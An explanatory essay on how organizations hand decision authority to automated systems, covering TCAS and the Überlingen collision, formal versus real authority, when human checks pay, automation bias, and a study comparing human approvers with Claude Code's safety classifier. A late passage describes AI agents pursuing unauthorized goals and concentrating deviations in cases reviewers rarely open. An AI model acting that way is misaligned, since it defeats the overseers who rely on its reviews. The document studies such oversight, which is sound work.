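# How institutions reassign human decision authority once an automated system is trusted

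## What does it mean to hand decision authority to an automated system?

An organization hands decision authority to an automated system when it lets the system's output settle a question that a person used to settle, such as whether to grant a loan or take down a post. Sometimes the organization writes the change into its rules, but often nobody writes it down, and the people who sign the decisions gradually stop disputing what the system proposes. Economists and human-factors engineers have both studied this process, mostly separately and in different terms. Aviation is a good place to start because the rule itself changed there and the reasons are on record.

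On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane bound for Brussels were converging at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air-accident bureau (BFU), gives the sequence of the last minute. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a computer aboard each aircraft, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain descended. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller, who then repeated the instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and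 collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

It is hard to tell from the rules in force that night whether the Tupolev's crew should have obeyed TCAS or air traffic control. The airline's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but it also put air traffic control first in avoiding collisions and listed the climb as a recommendation. BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. In 1997 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, had issued training guidance under which pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with air traffic control, and ICAO (2002) reminded its member states of this two months after the crash. But ICAO's operating procedures still left the choice to the pilot.

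ICAO then rewrote the procedures, though not because of Überlingen alone. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), which uses ICAO's general name for this type of equipment, traces the review to a report on a near miss over Japan in January 2001. There, too, a controller's instruction had conflicted with the system's and a crew had manoeuvred against the system. The new wording, in ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment* (2003), obliges pilots to follow the system's order "even if there is a conflict" with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. It kept a clause preserving the pilot's "best judgement and full authority". Britain's current rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, also covers the controller. Once a pilot reports a TCAS order, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over, and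 is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The controller therefore loses responsibility along with authority, a clearer transfer than most organizations make.

### Formal and real authority

Few transfers of authority are clearly documented. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws a distinction that makes the others easier to identify. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision, which may lie with someone who has no right to decide.

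Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose one project out of several. At the start neither knows what the projects are worth. The superior finds out with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise the odds by working harder. A superior who has found out picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. A superior who has not found out approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because on average the proposal brings her a fraction *α* of *B*, while a blind choice could turn out badly. With *g*(*E*) as the cost of her own inquiry, her expected payoff is

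*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*).

The middle term covers the cases in which she signs but the subordinate decides. These are a share (1 − *E*)·*e* of all cases, and you can't tell from her job description how large that share is.

Suppose the subordinate is a program that proposes an answer to every insurance claim. An officer must sign every payment but has time to study only one claim in ten, and approves the rest as proposed. The program then settles 90% of the claims. If the caseload triples while the officer's hours stay the same, it settles about 97%, even though the officer's formal authority has not changed.

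Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority from superiors to subordinates. A superior may have too much to oversee, or too little time before a decision is due. Several superiors may have to agree before any of them can intervene. A superior may also get involved too late. Aghion and Tirole observe that outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it. People who review software output are in a similar position, because the output arrives quickly, in bulk, and already complete.

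Part of their argument does not apply to machines. In the model, a main reason to give a subordinate formal authority is that people search harder for good projects when nobody can overrule them, but a program does not become more motivated when it is given authority. (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans have since directly modelled the choice between a person and an AI.) The part about information still applies, and BFU used similar reasoning to argue against leaving the choice to pilots. Its investigators wrote that the pilot should in principle have the final power of decision, but "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". In the dark, neither crew could tell from the other aircraft's lights which plane was higher.

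A system can also have formal authority that people don't follow in practice. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organization, used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. Pilots correctly followed between 38% and 55% of the system's orders, depending on the scoring method and how many seconds after the order their response was checked. For plain orders to climb or descend, the figure was at most 33%. Pilots as a profession seem never to have accepted the rule change, even though it was made nearly twenty years earlier.

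The details suggest a milder reading. One of the two scoring methods allows for reaction time and for how fast an aircraft can change its vertical speed. By that method, 55% of pilots were complying after eight seconds, and another 31% were moving in the right direction but too weakly. Only about one in seven did nothing, went the wrong way or overdid it. A pilot who climbs too slowly has probably accepted the machine's decision but carried it out badly, rather than overruled it. Michalski and Drozdowski did not look into the reasons, so it is unknown how much of the noncompliance was poor flying and how much was deliberate refusal.

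### The loop and the stages of a decision

Engineers and armed forces usually describe a person's role by their relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A human *in* the loop must approve each action before the system takes it. A human *on* the loop watches and can stop the system. A human *out* of the loop takes no part in the individual decision, though someone still chose the settings. One system may offer several of these modes, as the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems do.

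The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's formal authority, which can differ from how much that person actually decides. The insurance officer above is in the loop for every claim but decides only a tenth of them. The terms also don't specify which part of the work the person still does. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and argued that designers can automate each stage to a different degree. They used a ten-step scale for the deciding stage. Near the middle, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. One step up, it gives the person a limited time to veto. At the next step, it acts first and informs the person afterwards. These three steps correspond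 roughly to in, on and out of the loop, but only for the deciding stage.

Aircraft separation shows why the stages need separate treatment. The conflict alert in the Zurich control room gathered radar data and predicted when two aircraft would come too close, and the controller decided what to do. TCAS automates one more stage. It tracks nearby aircraft, predicts the conflict and selects the manoeuvre, which the pilot then flies. The pilot is still in the loop, because the aircraft does not climb until the pilot moves the controls, but under ICAO's rule the pilot has no choice about the manoeuvre except in an emergency.

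Airbus has since automated the acting stage as well. Crews had not reacted consistently to the alerts, so the company built a function that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre while the crew monitors (Airbus, 2023). According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, all A350s and A380s have it, as does every A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. On those aircraft, when the autopilot is engaged, the pilot has moved from in the loop to on the loop. This change handed over only the flying, because the decision had already moved to the system in 2003.

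Automating the early stages of a decision can also shift control over the later ones. A person who makes every decision but sees only the cases and facts that a program has selected has already given up some authority.

### Five kinds of change

Organizations in very different fields have moved authority in a small number of ways.

| Change | What the person does afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
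| Removing an approval layer | Nothing before the action | A bank's scoring program grants small loans that used to need a loan officer's signature. |
| Shortening the chain of command | Acts on the system's output without asking further up | A pilot obeys TCAS without waiting for the controller. |
| Replacing full review with sampling review | Checks a chosen fraction, usually after the fact | Laboratory staff re-examine one in ten of the slides that a program has passed as normal. |
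| Making the machine's answer the default | Objects, or lets it stand | An insurer pays what the program proposes unless a clerk objects the same day. |
| Moving the human to appeals | Looks only at cases that somebody contests | Software deletes a post, and a moderator reads it only if its author complains. |

Organizations often combine sampling, defaults and appeals, which differ in how much they reveal about the organization's mistakes. Sampling lets most individual errors through, but a random sample still yields an estimate of how many there are. A default loses that information unless someone checks separately, because the record looks the same whether the clerk agreed with the system or never looked at the case. Appeals bring in only the errors that hurt someone who notices and complains, so a borrower who should not have got a loan will not appeal, although someone whose post was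 wrongly deleted may well do so.

Shortening the chain of command also means losing the wider view of the person removed from it. The controller sees traffic that neither crew can see. The British rule therefore suspends the controller's role only until the conflict ends, when the crew returns to the controller's instructions.

Once an institution removes an approval layer, somebody has to reverse a bad decision after it takes effect, whereas a reviewer could have stopped it beforehand. Depending on the decision, reversing it may be inconvenient or impossible.

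### Trust, reliability and other reasons

Organizations act on their trust in a system, or what people believe about it, but the results depend on its reliability, or how it actually performs. People can trust a system too little or too much. They may ignore a good system for years, or, because a system did well on ordinary cases, they may trust it with an unusual one that it handles badly.

The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS depends unusually heavily on its users' trust. A credit-scoring program, by contrast, is no more accurate when loan officers trust it. The TCAS computers in two aircraft coordinate their first orders, so an order to climb is safest when the other crew obeys its order to descend. BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, therefore held that the system makes sense only if crews everywhere rely on it. At Überlingen, one crew obeyed its order to descend, while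 the other descended despite an order to climb, and the aircraft collided. TCAS can reverse its orders mid-manoeuvre, but the two aircraft never met the conditions for a reversal.

People who check an automated system's output can trust it too much in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the output even against contrary evidence, as when a nurse gives the dose on the screen although the open chart contradicts it. Automation complacency is the decline in attention to a system that people have rarely seen fail, as when a nurse stops opening the chart. Deferring to a system is not in itself bias or complacency. It is the right policy when the system has better information than the reviewer, but the reviewer often cannot tell whether it does.

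A human check can also be missing for reasons other than trust in a machine, as BFU found at Zurich on the night of the collision. The roster put two controllers on the night shift, but once traffic thinned out, one went to rest and the other covered both workstations. The arrangement was unofficial, but it made the nights more comfortable, and management had knowingly tolerated it for years in a company that was short of controllers. That night the remaining controller was busy with a delayed Airbus at the second workstation. Maintenance work had also disabled the visual part of the conflict alert, which would have flagged the two aircraft about two and a half minutes before they collided, and nobody had told the controller it was off.

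Institutions also remove human checks because of cost and speed. Even with TCAS, trust was one of several causes. The system is designed on the assumption that the pilot will begin the manoeuvre within five seconds of an order, or two and a half if the system has just strengthened the order, which leaves no time for a supervisor to confirm the order. ICAO called the system proven, but the reasons it gave for putting the system above the controller were that the controller may not know an order exists and that the orders in the two aircraft complement each other.

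An institution that removes a human reviewer after adopting an automated system has not necessarily done so because it trusts the system. The best evidence of trust would be a record of managers citing the system's performance when they dropped the check. Without such a record, it helps to look at departments that never got the system. If they lost their reviewers too, the budget is a more likely explanation.

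## When is a human check worth its cost?

An organization that checks every output of an automated system pays for every check but benefits only from those that catch a mistake. Let *p* be the system's error rate, *d* the catch rate (the share of errors that a reviewer notices and stops), *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of reviewing one case. The check is worth keeping when

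*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

A human check is worth its cost when the average loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the review. Suppose a program approves supplier invoices and a clerk reviews each approval at a cost of $4. If the program is wrong 2% of the time, the clerk catches 60% of its errors, and an uncaught error costs $500, each review prevents an average loss of $6. A better version of the program cuts the error rate to 0.5%, which lowers the average loss prevented to $1.50, so the review is no longer worth its cost. Later the company uses that version for large contracts, where an error costs $50,000. The clerk by then catches only 15% of errors, but each review prevents an average loss of $37.50 and is worth its cost again.

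| Situation | *p* | *d* | *L* | Loss prevented per review | Keep the $4 check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program, invoices | 2% | 60% | $500 | $6.00 | Yes |
| Better program, invoices | 0.5% | 60% | $500 | $1.50 | No |
| Better program, large contracts | 0.5% | 15% | $50,000 | $37.50 | Yes |

The check is worth most in the last row, even though the program is as accurate there as in the row above and the clerk is much worse. A company that drops a check because the system has become accurate has considered only one of the four numbers, and the stakes matter as much as accuracy. For the invoices, the check is no longer worth its cost once the error rate falls below about 1.3%. For the contracts, even with the inattentive clerk, it is worth its cost until the error rate falls below about 1 in 1,900.

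Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, but uses the error rate after review instead of the catch rate. Lonkar also wants firms to count the correct outputs that reviewers needlessly change. The losses from these changes belong in *c*, along with the reviewer's time and the delay. If the $4 in the first row covers only time and delay, and the clerk also overturns one in 200 correct approvals at a loss of $500 each, the cost rises to about $6.45 and the check costs more than it saves.

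The cost of review also varies by task. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms this cost, more than the frequency of errors, determines whether AI is worth using. A person can check a number copied from a form against the original in seconds. Checking a judgement may take nearly as long as making it, so a firm that reviews every judgement saves little by using the software.

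If all cases are alike, the rule implies reviewing every case or none. A company that reviews one case in ten when checks cost more than they save loses a little money on each review but gets an estimate of *p*. Cases are rarely all alike, though. If the system gives a usable confidence score, the company can apply the rule to each case and send people only the doubtful or expensive ones.

### Why the catch rate moves

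The formula treats *p* and *d* as separate numbers, but reviewers decide how hard to look, and a sensible reviewer looks less hard at a better system's output. Lijo (2026) calculates how much less in *Counting the Bandages*, assuming that the chance of missing an existing mistake falls exponentially with the time spent looking. In the worked example, finding a mistake takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it adds 600 minutes of later work. Once the AI's error rate is below about 0.85%, the reviewer minimizes expected total time by not checking at all.

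Above that threshold, the best amount of checking leaves errors in 0.85% of drafts, however often the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each and will catch 92% of the errors. If it is wrong in 2%, the reviewer should spend about four minutes on each and will catch 58%. The catch rate drops by a third although the reviewer has done nothing wrong. The more accurate AI saves review time but doesn't reduce the errors in finished drafts.

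A reviewer who overestimates the AI does worse. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts but the reviewer believes the figure is 1%. The reviewer then checks for less than a minute and lets through ten times as many errors. This saves about 12 minutes of review per draft, but the total time, including later work, rises by about 33 minutes. A manager who timed only the review would conclude that the reviewer had become more productive.

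The catch rate also depends on volume. When more outputs arrive than reviewers can examine properly, some go unread or all of them get less attention (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026). The institution's records may not show the problem, because they contain only the errors somebody caught.

### Who should decide when effort is a choice?

If people adjust their effort to the system they work with, an organization might get more effort from them by letting them make the final decision. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study this choice by adding an AI to a model like Aghion and Tirole's.

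As in that model, the organization gets *B* from its favourite project and only *αB* from the employee's favourite. The employee gets *b* from their own favourite and a fraction of that, *βb*, from the organization's. The AI's objective is the same as the organization's.

The organization first gives authority to either the AI or the employee. The employee, who knows how good the AI is, then chooses an effort *e* at a personal cost *g*(*e*). The employee learns the projects' payoffs with probability *e*, and the AI learns them with probability *E*. Whoever has authority picks a project if they know the payoffs. If only the other party knows them, that party's choice goes ahead. If neither knows, nobody gains anything.

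When the AI has authority, the expected payoffs are

organization: *E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B*

employee: *E·β·b* + (1 − *E*)·*e·b* − *g*(*e*).

When the employee has authority, they are

organization: *e·α·B* + (1 − *e*)·*E·B*

employee: *e·b* + (1 − *e*)·*E·β·b* − *g*(*e*).

The employee makes less effort when the AI has authority because the return to effort is lower. What the employee learns then matters only if the AI has learned nothing, so the return is (1 − *E*)·*b*. An employee with authority can always use what they learn, so the return is *b* minus what the AI would have delivered anyway, or (1 − *E·β*)·*b*. This is larger because *β* is less than one.

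When both parties know the payoffs, the AI picks the project worth *B* to the organization, whereas the employee would pick the one worth only *αB*. The only reason in this model to let the employee decide is therefore that the employee will then try harder.

To see how the two effects compare, let *B* = *b* = 1 and *α* = *β* = 0.9, and let effort cost *e*^(1+*γ*)/(1+*γ*). A lower *γ* means that effort responds more strongly to incentives. With an AI that finds the answer 60% of the time (*E* = 0.6), the results are:

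| Who decides | Effort, *γ* = 1 | Organization's payoff, *γ* = 1 | Effort, *γ* = 0.5 | Organization's payoff, *γ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.40 | **0.744** | 0.16 | 0.658 |
| Employee | 0.46 | 0.738 | 0.21 | **0.663** |

The AI should decide when *γ* is 1 and the employee when *γ* is 0.5. (These figures come directly from the payoffs above. The inequality that Athey and colleagues print for this type of cost function does not match those payoffs.)

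In both cases the better choice raises the payoff by less than 1%. Having an AI at all matters much more. Without one, the employee makes the maximum effort of 1 and the organization gets 0.9. With *γ* = 1 and the AI in charge, the organization gets less than that unless *E* is above about 0.89. The payoff is lowest, at 0.72, when the AI finds the answer 44% of the time. The employee tries less as the AI improves, and until the AI is very good, the lost effort lowers the payoff by more than the AI raises it.

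Giving authority back to the employee does not solve this, because an employee who can fall back on the AI also makes less effort when in charge. The organization is then worse off with the AI than without it until *E* reaches 0.9.

This result depends on the employee always finding the answer without AI. If the cost of effort doubles, so that the employee working alone succeeds only half the time, any AI, however weak, improves the organization's payoff. The danger is therefore greatest where people did the job very well before the system arrived.

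Athey and colleagues conclude that an organization that needs its employees' effort has reason to leave more decisions to them, and even to spend less on making the AI reliable. This conclusion depends on the claim that better AI makes people try less.

### Recruiters with better and worse software

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the claim on 181 professional recruiters. He hired them through a freelancing platform at their usual rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that measured people's mathematical skills, so every decision had a known right answer.

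The recruiters were randomly assigned either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was and practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback. The analysis covers the other 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

Recruiters without AI made the right decision 72.3% of the time. The 75% AI raised that by 3.1 percentage points and the 85% AI by 2.1, so recruiters with the worse AI did slightly better. That gap could easily be chance (p-value 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also took the recruiters' confidence into account, the worse AI's lead was borderline statistically significant (p-value 0.05 to 0.06).

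The evidence on time is stronger, though it doesn't fit the theory neatly. Recruiters without AI spent 20.2 seconds on each application. Those with the 85% AI spent 1.4 seconds less, a difference indistinguishable from zero, while those with the 75% AI spent ten seconds more, an increase of about half. Neither AI measurably reduced effort, although in Athey and colleagues' model people try hardest when they have no AI. Recruiters with the 75% AI may have needed the extra time to reconcile their own reading with advice they distrusted. They did not open significantly more sections of the applications.

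Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, that the recruiters' main fault was interfering too much and the company would have done better to remove them. The 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but the recruiters who used it were right only about 74% of the time. For every 100 applications, they must have changed about 11 more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Even recruiters whose AI was always right, and who had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases, overruled it about 15% of the time. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would reappear if the experiment were repeated, because the instructions for the two imperfect AIs differed by only a few words and one number.

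The evidence better supports Collins's reading for a task like this, where the software outperforms the people and mistakes do little harm. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) reached a similar result with a much larger group in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was evenly split. This drop in effort was too small to cancel the benefit of better information, and Agarwal and colleagues found no reason to give people a less informative AI.

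People in this experiment also trusted themselves too much. When the AI was fairly confident, they did worse than if they had accepted its answer. In a follow-up experiment, the best arrangement accepted the AI's answer when it was confident and sent the uncertain cases to people. It was right 74.9% of the time, compared with about 73.3% for the AI alone, which was GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would barely beat the AI alone.

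These reviewers had a high *c* in the formula, mostly because they overturned correct answers. Neither experiment involved decisions where an error would have cost $50,000, so neither shows that people should stop checking such decisions.

### Accountability, disasters, learning and divided aims

In the cost formula, the person who decides how carefully to check also bears the loss from an error, but a reviewer usually bears only part of it. Suppose an error costs the company $500, and the clerk expects a reprimand about as bad as losing $50. With the original program, a careful review saves the company $6 on average but is worth only 60 cents to the clerk. If the clerk would rather lose 60 cents than make the effort to read carefully, a rational clerk will sign without reading.

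Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this conflict. Their worker weighs the quantities in the formula, plus the cost of redoing the task and the chance of getting it wrong again. But the worker uses a private estimate of the loss, which differs from the loss the institution bears. They find that a small difference in how well two workers can spot errors may lead one to check carefully and the other to hand everything to the AI, even without bias or laziness. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) similarly finds that a reviewer who is more accurate than the AI may still rationally accept its answer, because overriding it takes more effort than the likely gain is worth. Raising the reviewer's own stake in the outcome weakens the effect.

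Rare disasters make *L* hard to estimate. Suppose most errors cost $500 but one in 10,000 costs $50 million. The average loss is then about $5,500, and with the better invoice program a check that catches 60% of errors of both kinds is worth $16.50 instead of $1.50. A company that has recorded 1,000 errors has about a 90% chance of never having seen the expensive kind, so if it relied on its records it would probably drop the check. The average also doesn't account for the added harm of a loss that would bankrupt the company.

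Errors may also come in clusters. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, examined two archives of AI agents' work and found that recent errors helped predict further ones, as when an agent misreads a file and bases its next steps on the mistake. In their model, a supervisor chooses how much to check, when to take over from the agent and when to hand control back, and each handover has a cost. The invoice check, which is worth its cost only above an error rate of about 1.3%, could then be worth restoring after an incident and dropping again once the risk falls. The evidence for clustering is exploratory, and Yan and colleagues tested the supervision policy only in simulations. Their model also holds the severity of incidents fixed, so it does not cover rare disasters.

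The simple rule also leaves out learning. An organization rarely knows *p* when it decides, and *p* may change when the supplier updates the system or new kinds of cases arrive. Each review provides evidence about *p* and a chance to stop an error, so a check that loses money on individual cases can still be worth keeping for a while. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) treats the amount of autonomy as something to set from evidence and reconsider as the system changes.

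In Athey and colleagues' main comparison, the AI always picks the organization's preferred project when it knows the payoffs. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an agent that values its owner's profits but also scores itself on a task the owner never authorized, and diverts some of its capacity to it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it is still rational to delegate to an AI whose aims differ from its owner's. Delegating every possible decision requires almost perfect agreement between their aims, but delegating one kind of decision can make sense with much less, provided the AI knows more than the owner or can do things the owner cannot. People use financial advisers for the same reason, even though they would rather not pay the fees.

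The catch rate is also less dependable when an AI's aims differ from the institution's. A clerk may catch 60% of accidental errors, which occur wherever the program happens to fail. An AI with different aims could concentrate its deviations in cases that reviewers rarely open, and 60% would then be a poor estimate of the share the clerk would catch.

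## How often do human reviewers catch a trusted system's mistakes?

In the experiments described here, people reviewing an automated system's work caught between about 5% and 60% of its mistakes. The invoice clerk in the last section's example caught 60%, which would be a good result in most experiments. Catch rates tend to be lowest when mistakes are rare and when the reviewer can't easily see the consequences of a wrong answer.

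### Pilots' gauges and radiologists' scans

The early evidence comes from flight simulators. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer, manage fuel and monitor an automated routine that detected malfunctions. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was, so complacency seems to depend on having other work to do.

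Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and an error of commission is following a wrong instruction from the system. *Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulator through 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the instruments never did. On six occasions the aid gave no alert, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six others the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

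Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events on average, 88.7 compared with 83.7 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. The aid would have done more harm than good only if a mistake on one of those 12 events were, on average, more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the others.

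The students underrated the aid, putting its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%. So Lijo's calculation in the last section, in which a reviewer who expects more errors looks harder, does not explain why they missed so much. Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes is probably not enough. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias and that experts have it too.

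Expertise offers some protection against a trusted system's mistakes, at least in radiology. In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast scans, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
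|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, cautions that these figures do not apply directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated. A run of ten correct suggestions may have encouraged trust, whereas a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would soon make its users suspicious.

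*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a sharper difference in a smaller experiment with nine readers. When an AI falsely marked an aneurysm on a brain scan, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans unremarkable, down from 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable with or without it. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

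### Why rare errors get past reviewers

A sensible reviewer spends less time on a more reliable system's output, as the last section showed. But even a reviewer who reads everything with the same care will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, because each doubtful case is then more likely to be a false alarm.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks. For correct outputs these impressions form a bell curve centred on 0, and for wrong outputs a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer objects when an impression exceeds some threshold. If *p* is the system's error rate, and missing an error is *k* times as bad as objecting to a correct output, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

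1 + ½ ln[(1 − *p*) / (*k·p*)].

| Error rate *p* | Badness of a miss *k* | Errors caught | Correct outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 1 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 49 | 84% | 16% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling correct outputs from errors in all three rows. When errors become ten times rarer, the catch rate drops from 62% to 17% only because the reviewer now needs more evidence before objecting. A reviewer who considers missing an error 49 times as bad as stopping a correct output catches most errors again, but also stops about one in six correct outputs, which few employers would tolerate for long.

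Rare errors also give reviewers few reminders that the system can fail. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes code by itself. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed them but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

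Programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to undo the warning from the failure. However, the 1 of 11 result comes from only six people, and over the whole experiment programmers did no better after a visible failure than before one.

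The programmers mostly didn't know when they had missed something. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent about six minutes on those tasks, compared with 11 on the ones where they found the defect. An organization will therefore learn little about its catch rate by asking reviewers how sure they are, and would do better to look at how long their reviews took.

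### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a much larger test on its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual review, the agent shows users a permission prompt asking them to approve each command or file change before it happens. In "auto mode", a separate AI classifier reviews each action instead and blocks the risky ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text had changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

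The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
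| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0% of the commands, and the classifier and testers together would have stopped 89.6%, or 943 commands. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. A company deciding whether to keep a person behind an automated check should use that 5% in the cost formula, because the person can add value only by catching what the check misses.

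These numbers have several limitations. The testers were not working on their own code, and developers who could lose their own files may well check more carefully. But the planted command was blatant, and real mistakes are often harder to spot. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between people, since testers who click through quickly might see more prompts in a session. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped safe commands in the study, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

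Anthropic also sells the product, and used the study to support making auto mode the default. Its staff already favoured auto mode. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic's Cat Wu had said the month before that with it the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". An independent study would be more convincing, but these problems can't easily explain such a wide gap. Even if developers on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 54%.

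Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### Do human overrides improve outcomes?

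Reviewers also overturn correct answers, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did. Economists have measured the net effect of human overrides in hiring and in bail decisions.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a computerized test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant over a green one. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than people hired without it. Managers who overruled the ratings more often ended up with recruits who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. If these managers had mostly been acting on information the test did not capture, their recruits should have stayed at least as long as other managers' recruits. Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, but it matters a lot in jobs with high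 turnover.

Bail is harder to study, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which first appeared in 2023, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang got around this by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. They found 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of the overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

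A court that banned all overrides would prevent the mistakes of the 90% of judges but lose the good judgement of the other 10%. It might do best to let only judges with a good record override, but it would need many cases per judge, with known outcomes, to tell skill from luck. Neither study covers rare disasters, where a single good override could prevent more harm than a great many bad ones cause.

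### Does requiring a human make a system safer?

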